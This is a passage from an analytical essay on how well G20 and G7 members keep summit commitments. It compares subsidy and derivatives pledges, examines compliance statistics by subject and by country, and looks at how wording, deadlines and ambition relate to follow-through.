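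Falling oil prices made several of these reforms easier, because drivers may hardly notice when a government frees prices just after the cost of oil has halved. The reforms were harder to maintain when oil rose again. Saudi Arabia capped petrol prices in 2021. In 2022, Mexico gave up fuel-tax revenue to hold prices down, state-owned fuel retailers in India froze pump prices for months, and Indonesia tripled its energy subsidy budget before raising fuel prices by about 30% in September. European governments also spent heavily that year to hold down gas and electricity bills.

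Other reforms were planned before the promise. Germany stopped subsidising hard-coal mining in 2018, and Canada finished phasing out a special tax allowance for oil sands in 2015. Both governments had announced these plans in 2007, so the Pittsburgh promise cannot have prompted them, but both later included them in their G20 strategies.

In 2023, 14 years after the promise, Canada became the first member to publish its own criteria for deciding when a subsidy is inefficient, which the promise had needed from the start. It also published guidelines to stop new inefficient subsidies.

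### Why the derivatives promise went further

The wording is the most obvious explanation. A regulator can tell whether clearing rules are in force, and nobody can tell whether a government has phased out a subsidy that it doesn't admit to having. The counts for the separate derivatives requirements point the same way. Trade reporting, which applied to all contracts, reached 23 members, while platform trading, with its "where appropriate", reached 13. But reporting a trade is also cheaper than moving it to a platform, and small markets may have no suitable platform. Exact wording did not get most members to meet the 2012 deadline either. It made their lateness visible, which is a smaller benefit. (Researchers have tested the effect of deadlines and named organisations on larger sets of promises.)

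The FSB may have made the difference by keeping regulators' attention on the promise for a decade, but its record with the ten members that lacked margin rules suggests that its influence is limited. Its work on Basel III, a set of capital and liquidity standards for banks that came out of the crisis, suggests the same. The FSB and the committee that wrote the standards have monitored them closely, yet members still haven't fully implemented them after nearly two decades. Monitoring may do more to help governments that already intend to act than to persuade those that don't.

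The crisis gave leaders a reason to act on derivatives but not on petrol prices. South Africa's G20 presidency concluded that the G20 has been most effective in times of crisis. This fits the early derivatives laws, which the United States passed in 2010 and the EU in 2012, but not the later capital rules. The number of members with final capital rules more than doubled between 2020 and 2022, over a decade after the crisis, as regulators worked through an existing international timetable.

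Regulators in the largest markets also wanted these rules before the leaders promised them. The US Treasury proposed central clearing for standardized OTC derivatives in May 2009, and the European Commission set out similar ideas in July. At Pittsburgh, the leaders turned these plans into a promise by all G20 members. The pattern of adoption fits this explanation, with fuller rules in the markets whose regulators had proposed them and gaps in smaller ones. The promise may still have helped by assuring each government that its banks wouldn't lose business to less regulated competitors.

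The Obama administration also wanted to end tax breaks for oil companies and had proposed this in its first budget in early 2009, but its support was not enough. The Congress that passed the derivatives law in 2010 left the tax breaks in place. This is the most informative comparison in the two records because the country, president, legislature and date of the summit promise are the same. The vagueness of the word "inefficient" in the subsidy promise cannot explain the failure to repeal the tax breaks, because the administration had produced an explicit list of them.

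The two promises differed in who stood to lose. Senators of both parties from oil-producing states would defend the tax breaks. The banks that dealt in derivatives also lobbied hard, but two years after the bailouts few politicians wanted to be seen helping them. The cost of clearing rules also falls on financial firms, and voters never see it on a bill. Ending a petrol subsidy raises prices for every driver at once, so governments in Mexico and Indonesia had reason to fear protests.

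Of the five explanations, domestic losers seem to fit the subsidy record best, and regulators' existing plans the derivatives record, though this judgement rests on a handful of episodes. At Pittsburgh all five favoured the derivatives promise, so comparing the two promises alone cannot show how much each explanation mattered, or whether a vaguer derivatives promise would have worked just as well. Separating the explanations would require promises on which they conflict, such as an exact and closely monitored promise to end a popular subsidy.

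A forecaster in 2009 who used a single rate for "promises by G20 leaders at Pittsburgh" would have been badly wrong about one of these two. Broad subject averages would not have helped much, because Kirton's compliance figures are only a few points apart, at 76% for financial regulation, 71% for energy and 70% for climate. It would have been better to ask which officials had to act, whether they already planned to, and which voters or industries would pay.

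## How follow-through differs by issue area and by government

Kirton's averages for financial regulation, energy and climate come from a summary of 447 assessments of the G20 record from 2008 to 2024. Each assessment scores one promise across all members.

| Subject | Assessments | Average | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macroeconomic policy | 40 | 81% | 2 |
| Terrorism | 6 | 77% | 6 |
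| Financial regulation | 24 | 76% | 3 |
| Labour and employment | 30 | 76% | 3 |
| Taxation | 34 | 75% | 3 |
| Digital matters | 19 | 75% | 3 |
| Migration and refugees | 3 | 74% | 9 |
| Energy | 28 | 71% | 3 |
| Health | 32 | 70% | 3 |
| Infrastructure | 9 | 70% | 5 |
| Climate | 55 | 70% | 2 |
| Food and agriculture | 16 | 70% | 4 |
| Reform of financial institutions | 11 | 69% | 5 |
| Environment | 13 | 69% | 4 |
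| Development | 61 | 68% | 2 |
| Trade and investment | 30 | 67% | 3 |
| Gender | 19 | 65% | 3 |
| Crime and corruption | 16 | 60% | 4 |
| Regional security | 1 | 48% | 15 |
| **All subjects** | **447** | **71%** | **1** |

### Which gaps are larger than noise?

The last column estimates how far chance could move each average, based on the spread of scores from the 2024 Rio summit. The 13 promises that Wu and Kaur assessed from that summit scored from 48% to 93%, with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. If scores from other summits vary as much, the average of n assessments has a standard error of 15/√n points, which is just under 4 points for the 16 assessments on crime and corruption.

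Macroeconomic policy scores 21 points higher than crime and corruption. The standard error of that gap is 15 × √(1/40 + 1/16), or about 4.4 points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Macroeconomic policy also scores clearly higher than climate, development, trade and gender, but not clearly higher than financial regulation, labour or taxation.

Most of the other gaps are doubtful. Financial regulation leads trade by 9 points, or 2.2 standard errors, which would normally count as statistically significant. But the 19 subjects form 171 pairs, and about nine of those would pass the same test by chance even if every subject had the same true rate.

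A chi-squared test avoids this problem by comparing all the subjects at once. The test statistic is 48, whereas chance alone would give about 18 and would exceed 29 only one time in twenty. Without macroeconomic policy and crime, the statistic for the other 17 subjects is 22, below the equivalent threshold of 26. The record therefore supports singling out one subject as better than the rest and one as worse, but not ranking the 17 in between.

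The test assumes a standard deviation of 15 points. The actual figure is about 11 for the New Delhi promises of 2023 and 18 for those from Kananaskis, and the overall result would hold for any standard deviation up to about 19. G20 leaders often renew old promises, which is a more serious problem because forty assessments of similar promises contain less information than forty independent ones. The real uncertainty is therefore larger than the table shows.

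Rapson and Kirton (2024), in *AI for Global Governance*, reached a similar conclusion from 7,940 individual scores for the G20 and 5,994 for the G7. They modelled whether a member fully kept a promise, which happened 54% of the time in the G20 and 62% in the G7. They estimate that a macroeconomic subject raises the G20 figure by 110%, which must refer to the odds, since a probability of 54% cannot double. Odds 2.1 times as high would raise the probability from 54% to 71%.

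That is a large effect, but subject, member, wording, ministerial meetings and economic conditions together explained only 8.3% of the variation in G20 scores and 7.3% in G7 scores. These figures are low even allowing for the measure used, which tends to give lower values than the usual R². Rapson and Kirton conclude that much of compliance may depend on unknown factors or be random.

They also published a list of the 20 New Delhi promises most at risk, seven months before Toronto's final scores. Toronto later scored only one of them, a promise to address the effects of war on the world economy. The model estimated that members had a 40–50% chance of keeping it and ranked China, Indonesia and Turkey as the most likely to fall short. Thirteen of 20 members (65%) received full marks, including China and Turkey. One promise isn't enough to discredit the model, but the model does leave much unexplained.

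### Do the same subjects do well in the G7?

| Subject | G7 promises assessed | G7 average | G20 average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 19 | 83% | – |
| Development | 62 | 77% | 68% |
| Climate | 103 | 74% | 70% |
| Digital matters | 22 | 74% | 75% |
| Trade | 55 | 70% | 67% |
| **All subjects** | | **78%** | **71%** |

The climate figure comes from *G7 performance on climate change*, in *G7 France: The Évian Summit*. The digital figure comes from Nancy Scott, a legal adviser to the G7 Research Group, and the Ukraine figure from Yudina's *G7 performance on Ukraine*.

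Follow-through on trade commitments is below average in both forums, though much of the G7 shortfall dates from before 2004. Follow-through on energy commitments is average in the G20 but 85% in the G7, according to G7 France: The Évian Summit. For digital commitments, it is above average in the G20 and below average in the G7.

Rapson and Kirton's regression results differ more sharply between the two forums. Promises about "international cooperation" have 138% higher odds of being kept than other promises in the G7, but 40% lower odds in the G20. Environmental promises also have better odds in one forum and worse odds in the other. Labour and terrorism promises do well in both, and gender promises do badly in both. The same research group scored both forums, and the forums' memberships overlap, so a stable pattern should produce more similar results.

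Scores within one subject can also vary widely from year to year. G7 climate promises scored 91% for 2023 and 50% for 2024. Yudina reports that every member fully kept its Ukraine promises from 2014 and 2022, the years of Russia's two invasions, but that those from 2016 scored only 56%. For Ukraine, how recently a shock occurred seems to matter more than the subject.

### How the choice of promises moves the averages

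The average compliance score for the 2017 Hamburg summit depends heavily on which promises researchers assess. *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) lists an average of 87%, while *The Substantial Performance of the G20's 2025 Johannesburg Summit* (Kirton, 2025) gives 65%, based on 43 promises. The member scores behind the 87% are all multiples of one seventeenth, so that average must cover 17 promises. If those 17 are among Kirton's 43, the other 26 averaged only about 50%.

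Hamburg is the extreme case. Across the 18 summits from 2008 to 2023, Kirton's average is lower than the original reports' average for 12, higher for three and the same for three. The mean difference is about four points. This is the best evidence so far on how well leaders keep the promises that aren't scored, and it suggests that scores based on priority commitments somewhat overstate compliance. It isn't conclusive, because the researchers probably did not choose the additional promises at random either.

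A subject's score also benefits if most of its assessments are recent. In the original reports, the three summits of 2009 and early 2010 averaged 62% to 64%, and the eight from 2016 to 2023 averaged 81%. Governments may have improved, or analysts may have become more generous or better at finding evidence. G20 leaders made no digital promises before 2015, so their 75% on digital issues comes entirely from the high-scoring years and may be mediocre for that period. The 76% for financial regulation is more impressive because it includes the low-scoring early summits.

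Most subject averages are also out of date. Kirton's latest assessment of financial regulation is from the 2018 summit, and for most other subjects it is from 2021 or earlier. The average for financial regulation therefore does not cover the recent slowdown that the Financial Stability Board is investigating.

### Why might some subjects do better?

One proposed explanation is that leaders follow through more on promises they can carry out themselves. Dobson finds that high scores on G7 development promises "consistently came from low-cost actions directly within leaders' control". The two lowest scores from Rio fit this explanation, since no government could get aid into Gaza (48%) or reform the United Nations (52%) by itself. But governments control their own fertilizer and labour market policies, and promises on those scored only 55% and 60%. There is also no sign in the promises of 1975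 to 1989 that leaders did better on measures under their direct control.

Follow-through may also be higher where an international organisation holds governments to their commitments. Kirton pairs six subjects with a core organisation, such as macroeconomic policy with the International Monetary Fund and labour with the International Labour Organization. These six average 74%, against 71% for all subjects, but most of that advantage comes from macroeconomic policy. When it is excluded and the averages are weighted by the number of assessments, the other five subjects average 72% and the 13 unpaired subjects average 69%, a gap that noise could easily produce. Trade is near the bottom, even though the World Trade Organization has binding rules. Several unpaired subjects, including health and energy, also have international organisations.

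The third possible explanation is that some promises are politically harder to keep at home, and it fits the highest and lowest scores best. Supporting growth is popular, while fighting corruption may require officials to investigate their colleagues and political allies, which could help explain the 60%. But nobody has measured how politically hard each promise is to keep, and it is easy to find a difficulty after seeing a low score.

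The way leaders word their promises could produce the same pattern. At Rio they said their fiscal policies would "safeguard fiscal sustainability and rebuild buffers", remain growth-friendly and encourage investment. That promise scored 83%, and a finance ministry can cite either spending cuts or new investment as evidence of keeping it. Macroeconomic policy may have the highest score in the table partly because its promises describe what finance ministries do anyway.

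### The Rio promises, government by government

Follow-through differs more consistently between governments than between issue areas. The table shows each member's score on the 13 Rio promises and its average final score for the 17 summits from London in 2009 to New Delhi in 2023, calculated from Raina and Batra's figures.

| Member | Rio, 2024 | Average, 2009–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 92% | 88% |
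| Brazil | 92% | 72% |
| United Kingdom | 88% | 88% |
| Japan | 88% | 79% |
| Canada | 81% | 87% |
| Australia | 81% | 86% |
| South Korea | 81% | 79% |
| Italy | 81% | 75% |
| Germany | 77% | 87% |
| France | 77% | 85% |
| China | 77% | 73% |
| Indonesia | 73% | 64% |
| India | 69% | 71% |
| South Africa | 69% | 65% |
| Turkey | 65% | 62% |
| Mexico | 62% | 71% |
| African Union | 58% | – |
| Saudi Arabia | 50% | 65% |
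| Russia | 42% | 71% |
| Argentina | 42% | 66% |
| United States | 27% | 81% |
| **All members** | **70%** | |

In the G20, Canada's compliance was above the summit average 16 times out of 17 and equal to it once, while Turkey's was below it 16 times. The order is similar in the G7, where the European Union and the United Kingdom lead on digital promises and Italy trails at 51%. Some of these differences may reflect how much evidence analysts can find. Hosting a summit seems to help, and Rapson and Kirton estimate that it raises a G20 member's odds of full compliance by 46%. Brazil, the host at Rio, fits that estimate, but India came 18th of 20 on the promises from its own summit.

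Small differences in members' scores at a single summit mean little. With 13 promises, a one-step change in the rating of one promise moves a member's score by almost four points, and the standard error for a typical member is about nine points.

The United States is far outside that range. It scored 27% at Rio, the lowest of any member, and its previous low in these 17 summits was 67%. It received −1, the score for failure, on eight promises, including those on biodiversity, health and fiscal policy. Those eight are almost a third of the summit's 25 failures, but the US score is one of 21 in the summit average, so leaving it out would raise the average only from 70% to 72%.

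Of the 272 individual scores for Rio, 135 (50%) are for full compliance, 112 for partial compliance and 25 for failure to comply. None of the 13 promises had full compliance from every member, and only two had at least partial compliance from every scored member.

### Do governments keep their own promises better than inherited ones?

President Biden agreed to the Rio promises in November 2024, two months before President Trump took office. Trump himself agreed to the Kananaskis promises in June 2025. Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen score the United States at 73% on the Kananaskis promises, 46 points higher than on the Rio promises. An obvious explanation is that governments feel bound by their own promises but not by their predecessors'.

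Trump was in office for most of the first scoring period and all of the second, though the two overlap only from June to early November 2025. The content of the promises differs much more. On biodiversity, the United States received −1 for Rio and +1 for Kananaskis. The Rio promise was to carry out a framework under a United Nations convention that the United States has never joined. The Kananaskis promise was to take "actions that support biological diversity and restore nature", which almost any conservation project would satisfy. The United States earned its two full marks for Rio on energy supply chains, including critical minerals, and on fertilizer shortages, both close to the new administration's interests.

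The gap nearly disappears within the G7. The United States scored 75% on the promises Biden made at the Apulia summit, although he was in office for over half of the period the score covers.

Earlier changes of government allow a broader test. Seven times between 2015 and 2023, a president from a rival party took office within five months of a G20 summit. For each case, the next table shows how many points above or below the summit average the country scored, first on the promises the new president inherited and then on those from the new president's first summit.

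| New president | Inherited promises | Own promises | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macri, Argentina, 2015 | −1 | +2 | +3 |
| Trump, United States, 2017 | −9 | −19 | −10 |
| López Obrador, Mexico, 2018 | +2 | −3 | −5 |
| Bolsonaro, Brazil, 2019 | +7 | −5 | −12 |
| Biden, United States, 2021 | +7 | +8 | +1 |
| Lula, Brazil, 2023 | −1 | +9 | +10 |
| Milei, Argentina, 2023 | −7 | −28 | −21 |

Only three of the seven did better on their own promises, and on average they did five points worse. (For Biden's first summit, in Rome, the raw scores in Raina and Batra's table mostly duplicate the next summit's interim ones, so the comparison uses the percentages.)

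This test has confounders too. Each summit produces different promises, and the outgoing government is in office for part of the period in which inherited promises are assessed. The *2016 Hangzhou G20 Summit Final Compliance Report* (Scott, Wang and colleagues, 2017) covers September 2016 to July 2017, and Obama was president for over four months of that. The Riyadh promises that Biden inherited are a cleaner case, because he was in office for eight of the ten months covered by the G20 Research Group's *2020 G20 Riyadh Summit Final Compliance Report* (2021). The United States scored 93% on them, although Trump had made them.

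Ownership therefore seems to matter less than whether a new government wants to reverse the policy in question. Argentina scored 42% even though Milei signed the Rio declaration. A government that rejects a summit may still support part of its agenda. The United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, but Kirton notes that it made by far the largest contribution, $4.6 billion, to a global health fund that raised just over $11 billion in the same city the day before.

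### A second scoring team

The Toronto team used to share the work of scoring the G20 with a team in Moscow, based first at the Higher School of Economics and then at the Russian Presidential Academy of National Economy and Public Administration (RANEPA). The two teams have published separately since the 2023 New Delhi summit.

If the two teams scored the same promises independently, their disagreements would show how much a score depends on the scorer. The joint years can't show this because the teams scored those summits together. For the 2018 Buenos Aires summit, which they scored jointly, *Monitoring and evaluating the level of fulfillment of commitments made by leaders* (Larionova, Ignatov and Popova, 2020) gives 77.6% and Toronto gives 78%.

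The Russian researchers' later work is also inconclusive. Ignatov and Larionova (2025), reviewing 2024 in *Russia in key international institutions*, say that data on a trade promise from New Delhi show a widening gap between rhetoric and reality. They give no score, and none of the nine New Delhi promises that Toronto assessed concerns trade. Ignatov, Larionova and colleagues (2026), in *Russia in key international institutions*, report that BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Russia and China, fulfilled 83% of the key promises from its 2024 summit. That is well above the 70% Toronto found for the G20's Rio summit, but the members and the promises are different.

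Two teams using the same three-point scale can measure compliance over different periods. Larionova (2012), in *Mapping G20 Decisions Implementation*, counted everything members did between making a promise and October 2012, so members had almost four years to keep a promise from 2008. The Toronto team would have stopped counting at the next summit.

A difference between the teams would be most likely to show in Russia's own scores. In the last joint report, on the 2022 Bali summit, Russia scored 60%, 18 points below average. In Toronto's first separate report, it scored 50%, 35 points below average. The Moscow team may have found Russian evidence that Toronto's analysts now miss, or may have read the evidence more generously. But the war in Ukraine was also changing Russian policy, and Toronto's report covered different promises from the joint one. To separate these explanations, both teams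 would have to score the same promises without seeing each other's results.

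## Whether precise and strongly worded promises are kept more often

Leaders choose the words of a promise, so wording is one of the few influences on follow-through that they fully control. A forecaster can also read it on the day a declaration appears. Researchers have looked mainly at three properties of the text, and they often run them together:

- **Binding level** is how strongly the verb ties the members. "We will adopt" binds them more than "we reiterate".
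- **Precision** is how exactly the text says who must do what, how much and by when.
- **Ambition** is how far the promise would move governments from what they already do.

A promise can rate high on verb strength, precision or ambition and low on another of the three, as five promises from the Kananaskis summit show. The verb ratings below follow Toronto's 2026 list, and the precision and ambition ratings are rough judgements.

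| Promise | Binding level | Precision | Ambition | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerals markets | Low ("develop a roadmap") | High | High | 31% |
| Peace in the Middle East | Low ("reiterate") | Low | Low | 81% |
| Forests | High ("align with") | Medium (a halt to losses by 2030) | High | 75% |
| Biodiversity | High ("taking actions") | Low | Low | 100% |
| Border management | High ("determined to enhance") | Low | Medium | 100% |

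The minerals promise is the most precise of the five, and the G7 leaders also told ministers to set milestones for it. At the closing press conference of the ministers' meeting, Canada's energy minister announced that the ministers had endorsed the roadmap (Hodgson 2025, *Speaking Remarks for the Closing Press Conference*). If the leaders had promised only to "work together on minerals", the roadmap would probably have earned every member at least partial credit, including the three that scored −1.

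### Do stronger verbs go with higher scores?

In *Ambition-Adjusted G7 Commitments and Compliance*, Kirton (2026) sorted promises by their verbs and compared their compliance scores. High-binding verbs, such as *adopt*, *build*, *enhance* or *dismantle*, commit members to do more than before, while low-binding verbs, such as *continue*, *sustain*, *support* or *reaffirm*, do not. Kirton treats this distinction as a measure of ambition.

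| Summit | High-binding | Low-binding |
|---|---|---|
| Lyon, 1996 | 78% (12 promises) | 60% (9 promises) |
| Kananaskis, interim scores, as Kirton reports them | 78% (12 promises) | 35% (8 promises) |
| Kananaskis, interim scores, unadjusted | 78% | about 70% |
| Kananaskis, final scores | 84% | 74% |

The 35% is not a compliance rate. In its coding manual, the Global Governance Program explains that the method halves the score of every low-binding promise before averaging. It then weights the two groups by their share of the promises:

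0.6 × 78 + 0.4 × 35 = 61%

This 61% is the "ambition-adjusted" score for Kananaskis. Without the halving, the low group averages about 70% and the overall score is 75% (0.6 × 78 + 0.4 × 70), which matches the published interim average.

Some discount for easy promises is reasonable when rating a whole summit, because keeping them achieves less, although a discount of exactly half is arbitrary. But it is a mistake to treat the discounted figure as evidence about behaviour. Kirton calls it perhaps paradoxical that the harder promises had 78% compliance and the easier, low-binding ones only 35%. Under this method, though, a low-binding promise can't score above 50%, so the eight easier promises would have trailed even if every member had kept them in full.

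Kirton doesn't list the eight promises, but exactly eight of the 20 use low-binding verbs: those on the Middle East, pressure on Russia, AI for small firms, minerals projects, minerals markets, debt, infrastructure and support for targets of transnational repression. Splitting the final scores this way gives the averages in the table, 74% for these eight and 84% for the rest. Without the minerals roadmap, the low-binding group averages 80%, which closes more than half of the gap.

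The Lyon result also depends heavily on two of the nine low-binding promises, one on enforcing United Nations resolutions against Iraq and Libya and the other on funding an energy organisation for the Korean peninsula. Each scored 25%, while the other seven average 70%. The gap at each summit has a standard error of about nine points, so the 18-point gap at Lyon is borderline statistically significant and the 10-point gap at Kananaskis could easily be chance.

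A bigger problem is that the verb lists keep changing. An older list from 2020, still in the coding manual, puts *will* and *will support* in the high group. Four of the eight low-binding Kananaskis promises begin with "we will", including the minerals roadmap. If these four move to the high group, it averages 80% and the low group 81%, so the gap disappears. The same change at Lyon widens the gap, to 76% against 52%, but leaves only five promises in the low group, including the two that scored 25%.

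The verb is also a poor guide to how ambitious a commitment is. Under Kirton's test, "taking actions that support biological diversity" counts as ambitious, but creating minimum standards for the world's minerals markets does not.

### Measuring ambition by content

An earlier Toronto study, *Do Ambitious G7 Commitments Secure Less Compliance?* (Burton, 2016), found the opposite. It measured ambition by what was promised, and sorted 108 promises from the six summits of 2010 to 2015 into four groups. The least ambitious promises specify neither an instrument nor an outcome. Next come promises with only an instrument, such as more aid, then those with only an outcome, such as faster growth. The most ambitious have both.

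Burton reports that higher ambition went with lower compliance (a correlation of −0.78). The 2010 Muskoka summit had the highest ambition (94%) and the lowest compliance (73%), while the 2015 Elmau summit had the lowest ambition (70%) and the highest compliance (88%).

That correlation is much weaker evidence than it looks. Burton compared each summit's average ambition with its average compliance, so the sample seems to be six summits rather than 108 promises. With a sample of six, a correlation must be above 0.81 or below -0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Compliance also rose over these years, possibly for other reasons, such as changes in the subjects of the promises. Burton cautions that the effect of ambition will remain unknown until someone examines those reasons.

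Ranking a promised outcome above a promised instrument is also questionable. A government may have to do less to keep a promise to raise growth than a promise to spend a specific sum, because growth may rise without government action.

### Deadlines, money and other compliance catalysts

Toronto's coders also mark each promise for more than 20 "compliance catalysts", which are features of the text that might affect whether governments keep it. Examples are a deadline, a numerical target, a sum of money, a named organisation and a pledge to report back. Each catalyst is scored 1 if present and 0 if absent, however often it appears. Some coding rules are generous. A promise of "full implementation" counts as having a numerical target because "fully" is taken to mean 100%, and a promise can be credited with a catalyst that appears in a neighbouring sentence.

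The largest tests are two regressions on G20 data. Kirton and Rapson's *Raising compliance with G20 commitments* used 5,407 individual scores on 277 promises from 2008 to 2018, controlling for the size of members' economies and the year. Rapson and Kirton's later regression models full compliance, and the last column below converts its odds into a probability, starting from the G20's average of 54%.

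| Feature | Change in score, earlier study | Change in odds, later study | Chance of full compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-binding verb | +12 points | +37% | 62% |
| Specific date | −15 points | −40% | 41% |
| Multi-year timeframe | – | −37% | 43% |
| Sum of money | – | −55% | 35% |
| Ministers' meeting (before the summit, in the later study) | +4 points | +55% | 65% |

The two studies agree on verbs and dates, but they draw on overlapping data, so their agreement adds little evidence. The effective sample is also much smaller than the number of scores, because all members' scores on one promise share the same wording. The earlier study therefore has only 277 texts to compare. A significance test that treats the 5,407 scores as independent will make the effects of wording look more certain than they are, and Kirton and Rapson don't mention correcting for this.

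Some of Kirton and Rapson's other results are hard to explain. For example, follow-through falls as the number of promises made at a summit grows to 236, then rises beyond that point. They warn against concluding that any of the effects is definitely causal, but consider verbs and ministers' meetings the most plausible causes. They suggest that strong language creates a shared sense of urgency.

Studies of single subjects often disagree with these overall results:

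| Feature | Goes with higher scores | Goes with lower scores |
|---|---|---|
| High-binding verb | G20 overall; G7 energy (86% against 81%); G7 climate (75% against 72%) | – |
| Deadline | G20 climate, if within six months; G7 climate, slightly (76% against a 74% average) | G20 overall |
| Sum of money | G7 gender equality | G20 overall |
| Named organisation | G20 climate, if it is the UN climate body (85%, ten points above the rest) | G7 energy (78% against an 85% average) |

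The G7 energy figures, the 76% figure for climate promises with deadlines, and the gender result come from separate articles in *G7 France: The Évian Summit*. Ella Kokotsis wrote the article on energy and Julia Kulik the one on gender. The other climate results come from *Creating Compliance with G20 and G7 Climate Change Commitments* (Kirton, Warren and Rapson, 2021).

Strong verbs are the most consistently linked to higher compliance, but the two G7 gaps in the table's first row are only five and three points. Kirton and colleagues contradict themselves on G20 climate promises. They say in their introduction that compliance was higher for low-binding promises, but in their analysis it averages 77% for the seven high-binding promises, ten points higher than for the 14 low-binding ones. The benefit of naming the UN climate body also depends on which references they count. Average compliance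 drops from 85% to 68% when they include references to the agreements, meetings and funds created under its convention.

The association between deadlines and compliance changes sign most clearly, and differences in the length of deadlines may explain why. A six-month deadline falls within the year that analysts assess, and officials who miss it will have to explain themselves at the next summit. A ten-year deadline puts less pressure on the current government, but analysts can still judge a member to be behind schedule.

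Precision in a broader sense might help. Kulik finds that the least-kept G7 promises on gender equality lacked specificity, and that promises on the subject with at least one catalyst averaged 76% compliance, against 73% for those with none. Kirton's review of G20 compliance also lists "specificity" among the features associated with better follow-through on health. But the features differ for almost every subject. For macroeconomic policy, energy and gender, they include high-binding verbs, and for the reform of financial institutions, they include deadlines.

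Chance could produce this variation between subjects, though different subjects may also need different wording. With 20 catalysts and 19 subjects, researchers can make 380 comparisons for the G20 alone, and about 19 would be statistically significant at the 5% level even if wording had no effect. Many of the groups are also very small. In figures compiled by Shelepov (2018), promises with a self-accountability mechanism have the highest average, +0.64 (82%), but there are only four of them.

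### Can a model predict which promises governments will keep?

Rapson and Kirton also used these features to build a forecasting tool. They trained models on some of the past scores and tested them on scores held out from training. A logistic regression was right 67% of the time, a modest improvement on guessing "fully kept" every time, which would be right for about 62% of G7 scores and 54% of G20 scores.

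A random forest did much better, with 88% accuracy for the G7 and 86% for the G20. It takes the most common prediction from 500 decision trees, each of which sorts the cases by a series of questions about the promise, the member and the economy. Random forests can find combinations of features that a simple regression misses, so some improvement is plausible.

But the high accuracy may come partly from how the researchers split the data, which they don't describe. If they divided individual scores at random, a promise with 20 scores might have 15 in the training set and five in the holdout set. The forest could then predict the five from the other 15, because all 20 share the promise's unusual combination of features. This wouldn't work for a new declaration, which has no scores for any member.

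Rapson and Kirton recommend that summit organisers use the tool while the leaders are still meeting. To show that it works for this, they would need to train it on summits up to a certain year and test it on all the promises from the next summit. Until someone does this, 67% is a safer estimate of its accuracy than 86%, and even that may be too high for a new summit.

### Why the effect of wording is hard to measure

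Precise promises are harder to score well on, even if governments put the same effort into them. Suppose a government has an 80% chance of carrying out any one element of a promise. If the promise has five elements, all required and independent of each other, the chance of full compliance is 0.8^5, or 33%. The Toronto analysts usually require most elements rather than all, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

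The choice of which promises to score distorts the comparison between vague and precise ones. The vaguest statements fail Toronto's precision test, so analysts don't count them as commitments or score them. Some of the most precise promises also go unscored because analysts can assess only a few. Shelepov lists 42 promises with a numerical target, of which researchers had assessed two. Most studies therefore compare moderately vague promises with moderately precise ones.

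Governments may also write precisely where they already mean to act. At Pittsburgh, the leaders could be exact about derivatives because regulators in the largest markets had already drafted plans. Leaders may likewise choose a strong verb because no member objected to the policy, in which case the verb reflects agreement and doesn't cause follow-through. This would make precise and strongly worded promises look more effective than they are, while the stricter scoring makes precise ones look less effective. The wording could therefore help or hurt follow-through even if its measured effect is near zero.

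Researchers could remove the scoring problem by judging governments' actions on a subject by the same standard every year, regardless of that year's wording. They could then see whether governments did more in years when the leaders' promise was stronger. It would still be difficult to tell whether the wording caused the action or reflected what governments already intended to do. This might be possible where negotiators changed the wording late for reasons unrelated to policy, such as a dispute between two members over another paragraph.

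A forecaster has less need to separate the two, because strong verbs are useful for prediction even if governments choose them because they already intend to act. The G20 results suggest raising an estimate slightly when a commitment uses a strong verb and lowering it considerably when it includes a sum of money or a distant date, at least when forecasting what Toronto's analysts will conclude.

### Are high scores a sign of shallow promises?

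The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that governments may keep most of their international agreements because those agreements require little of them. They defined an agreement's depth as how far it makes governments depart from what they would otherwise have done. Governments gain more by cheating on a deeper agreement, so it needs stronger enforcement. Without enforcement, governments will tend to sign shallow agreements and keep them.

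Suppose one government was going to raise research spending by 9% anyway, promises 10% and delivers 10%. Another was going to raise it by 2%, promises 10% and delivers 7%. Only the first government has kept its promise in full, but its promise may have added just one percentage point, while the second government's may have added five.

Downs and his colleagues were responding to the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, who argued that governments generally try to comply. The Chayeses attributed most breaches to ambiguous texts, limited capacity and the time needed to make changes, so they thought clearer wording and technical help would do more good than punishment.

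Summit promises have no formal enforcement, so the shallow-promise argument should apply to them strongly. An official who prepared the 1997 Denver summit for one of the leaders said summits tend to "under-promise and over-deliver". Kokotsis and Daniels reject this, citing the comparison with OECD forecasts that found the economic promises of 1975 to 1989 ambitious. But those promises also had low scores, as Downs and his colleagues would expect of deep promises without enforcement. The much higher scores since then could reflect shallower promises.

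Verbs give no sign that scored promises became shallower between 1996 and 2025, although they measure depth badly. Among the promises that researchers chose to score, 57% of the 21 from 1996 had high-binding verbs, as did 60% of the 20 from 2025. Kirton's figures of 93% for 1975, 51% for 1996 and 60% for 2025 can't be compared directly, because the first two cover every promise from the summit and the third covers only the scored ones.

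The low scores for G20 promises that mention money fit the argument better, because keeping such promises usually costs a government something. The Gleneagles aid promise also fits, because although donors missed their target by a wide margin, aid still rose, and if the summit caused even part of that increase, it raised aid more than a modest promise that everyone kept would have.

One reply is that shallow agreements can lead to deeper ones. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer required no specific cuts in harmful chemicals. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to halve their use of the main ones, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase them out. This is a good example of gradual deepening, but it also supports the case for enforcement, because the protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it.

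Another reply is that agreements can change behaviour even after researchers allow for what governments already intended. In 2000, the political scientist Beth Simmons found that countries that had accepted an International Monetary Fund obligation not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions later imposed fewer restrictions than countries that had not. Jana von Stein objected in 2005 that the countries that accepted were already different, and found that this difference explained much of the apparent effect. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then matched countries with similar histories and still found an effect.

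This exchange makes it hard to dismiss all high compliance as shallow, but the obligation was legally binding and the Fund monitored it. G7 researchers can't easily copy the method of comparing countries that accepted the Fund's obligation with similar countries that did not, because every G7 member normally signs the same declaration.

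## What governments promised on AI and what they did, 2018 to 2026

Toronto's analysts have scored G7 promises on artificial intelligence (AI) well above the group's average, but the promises they scored are shallow. In *G7 AI Governance*, Kirton (2025) puts the average for AI promises at 92%, against 78% for G7 promises on all subjects. He concludes that governments carry out their leaders' joint promises at home.

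That average comes from four promises out of 127.

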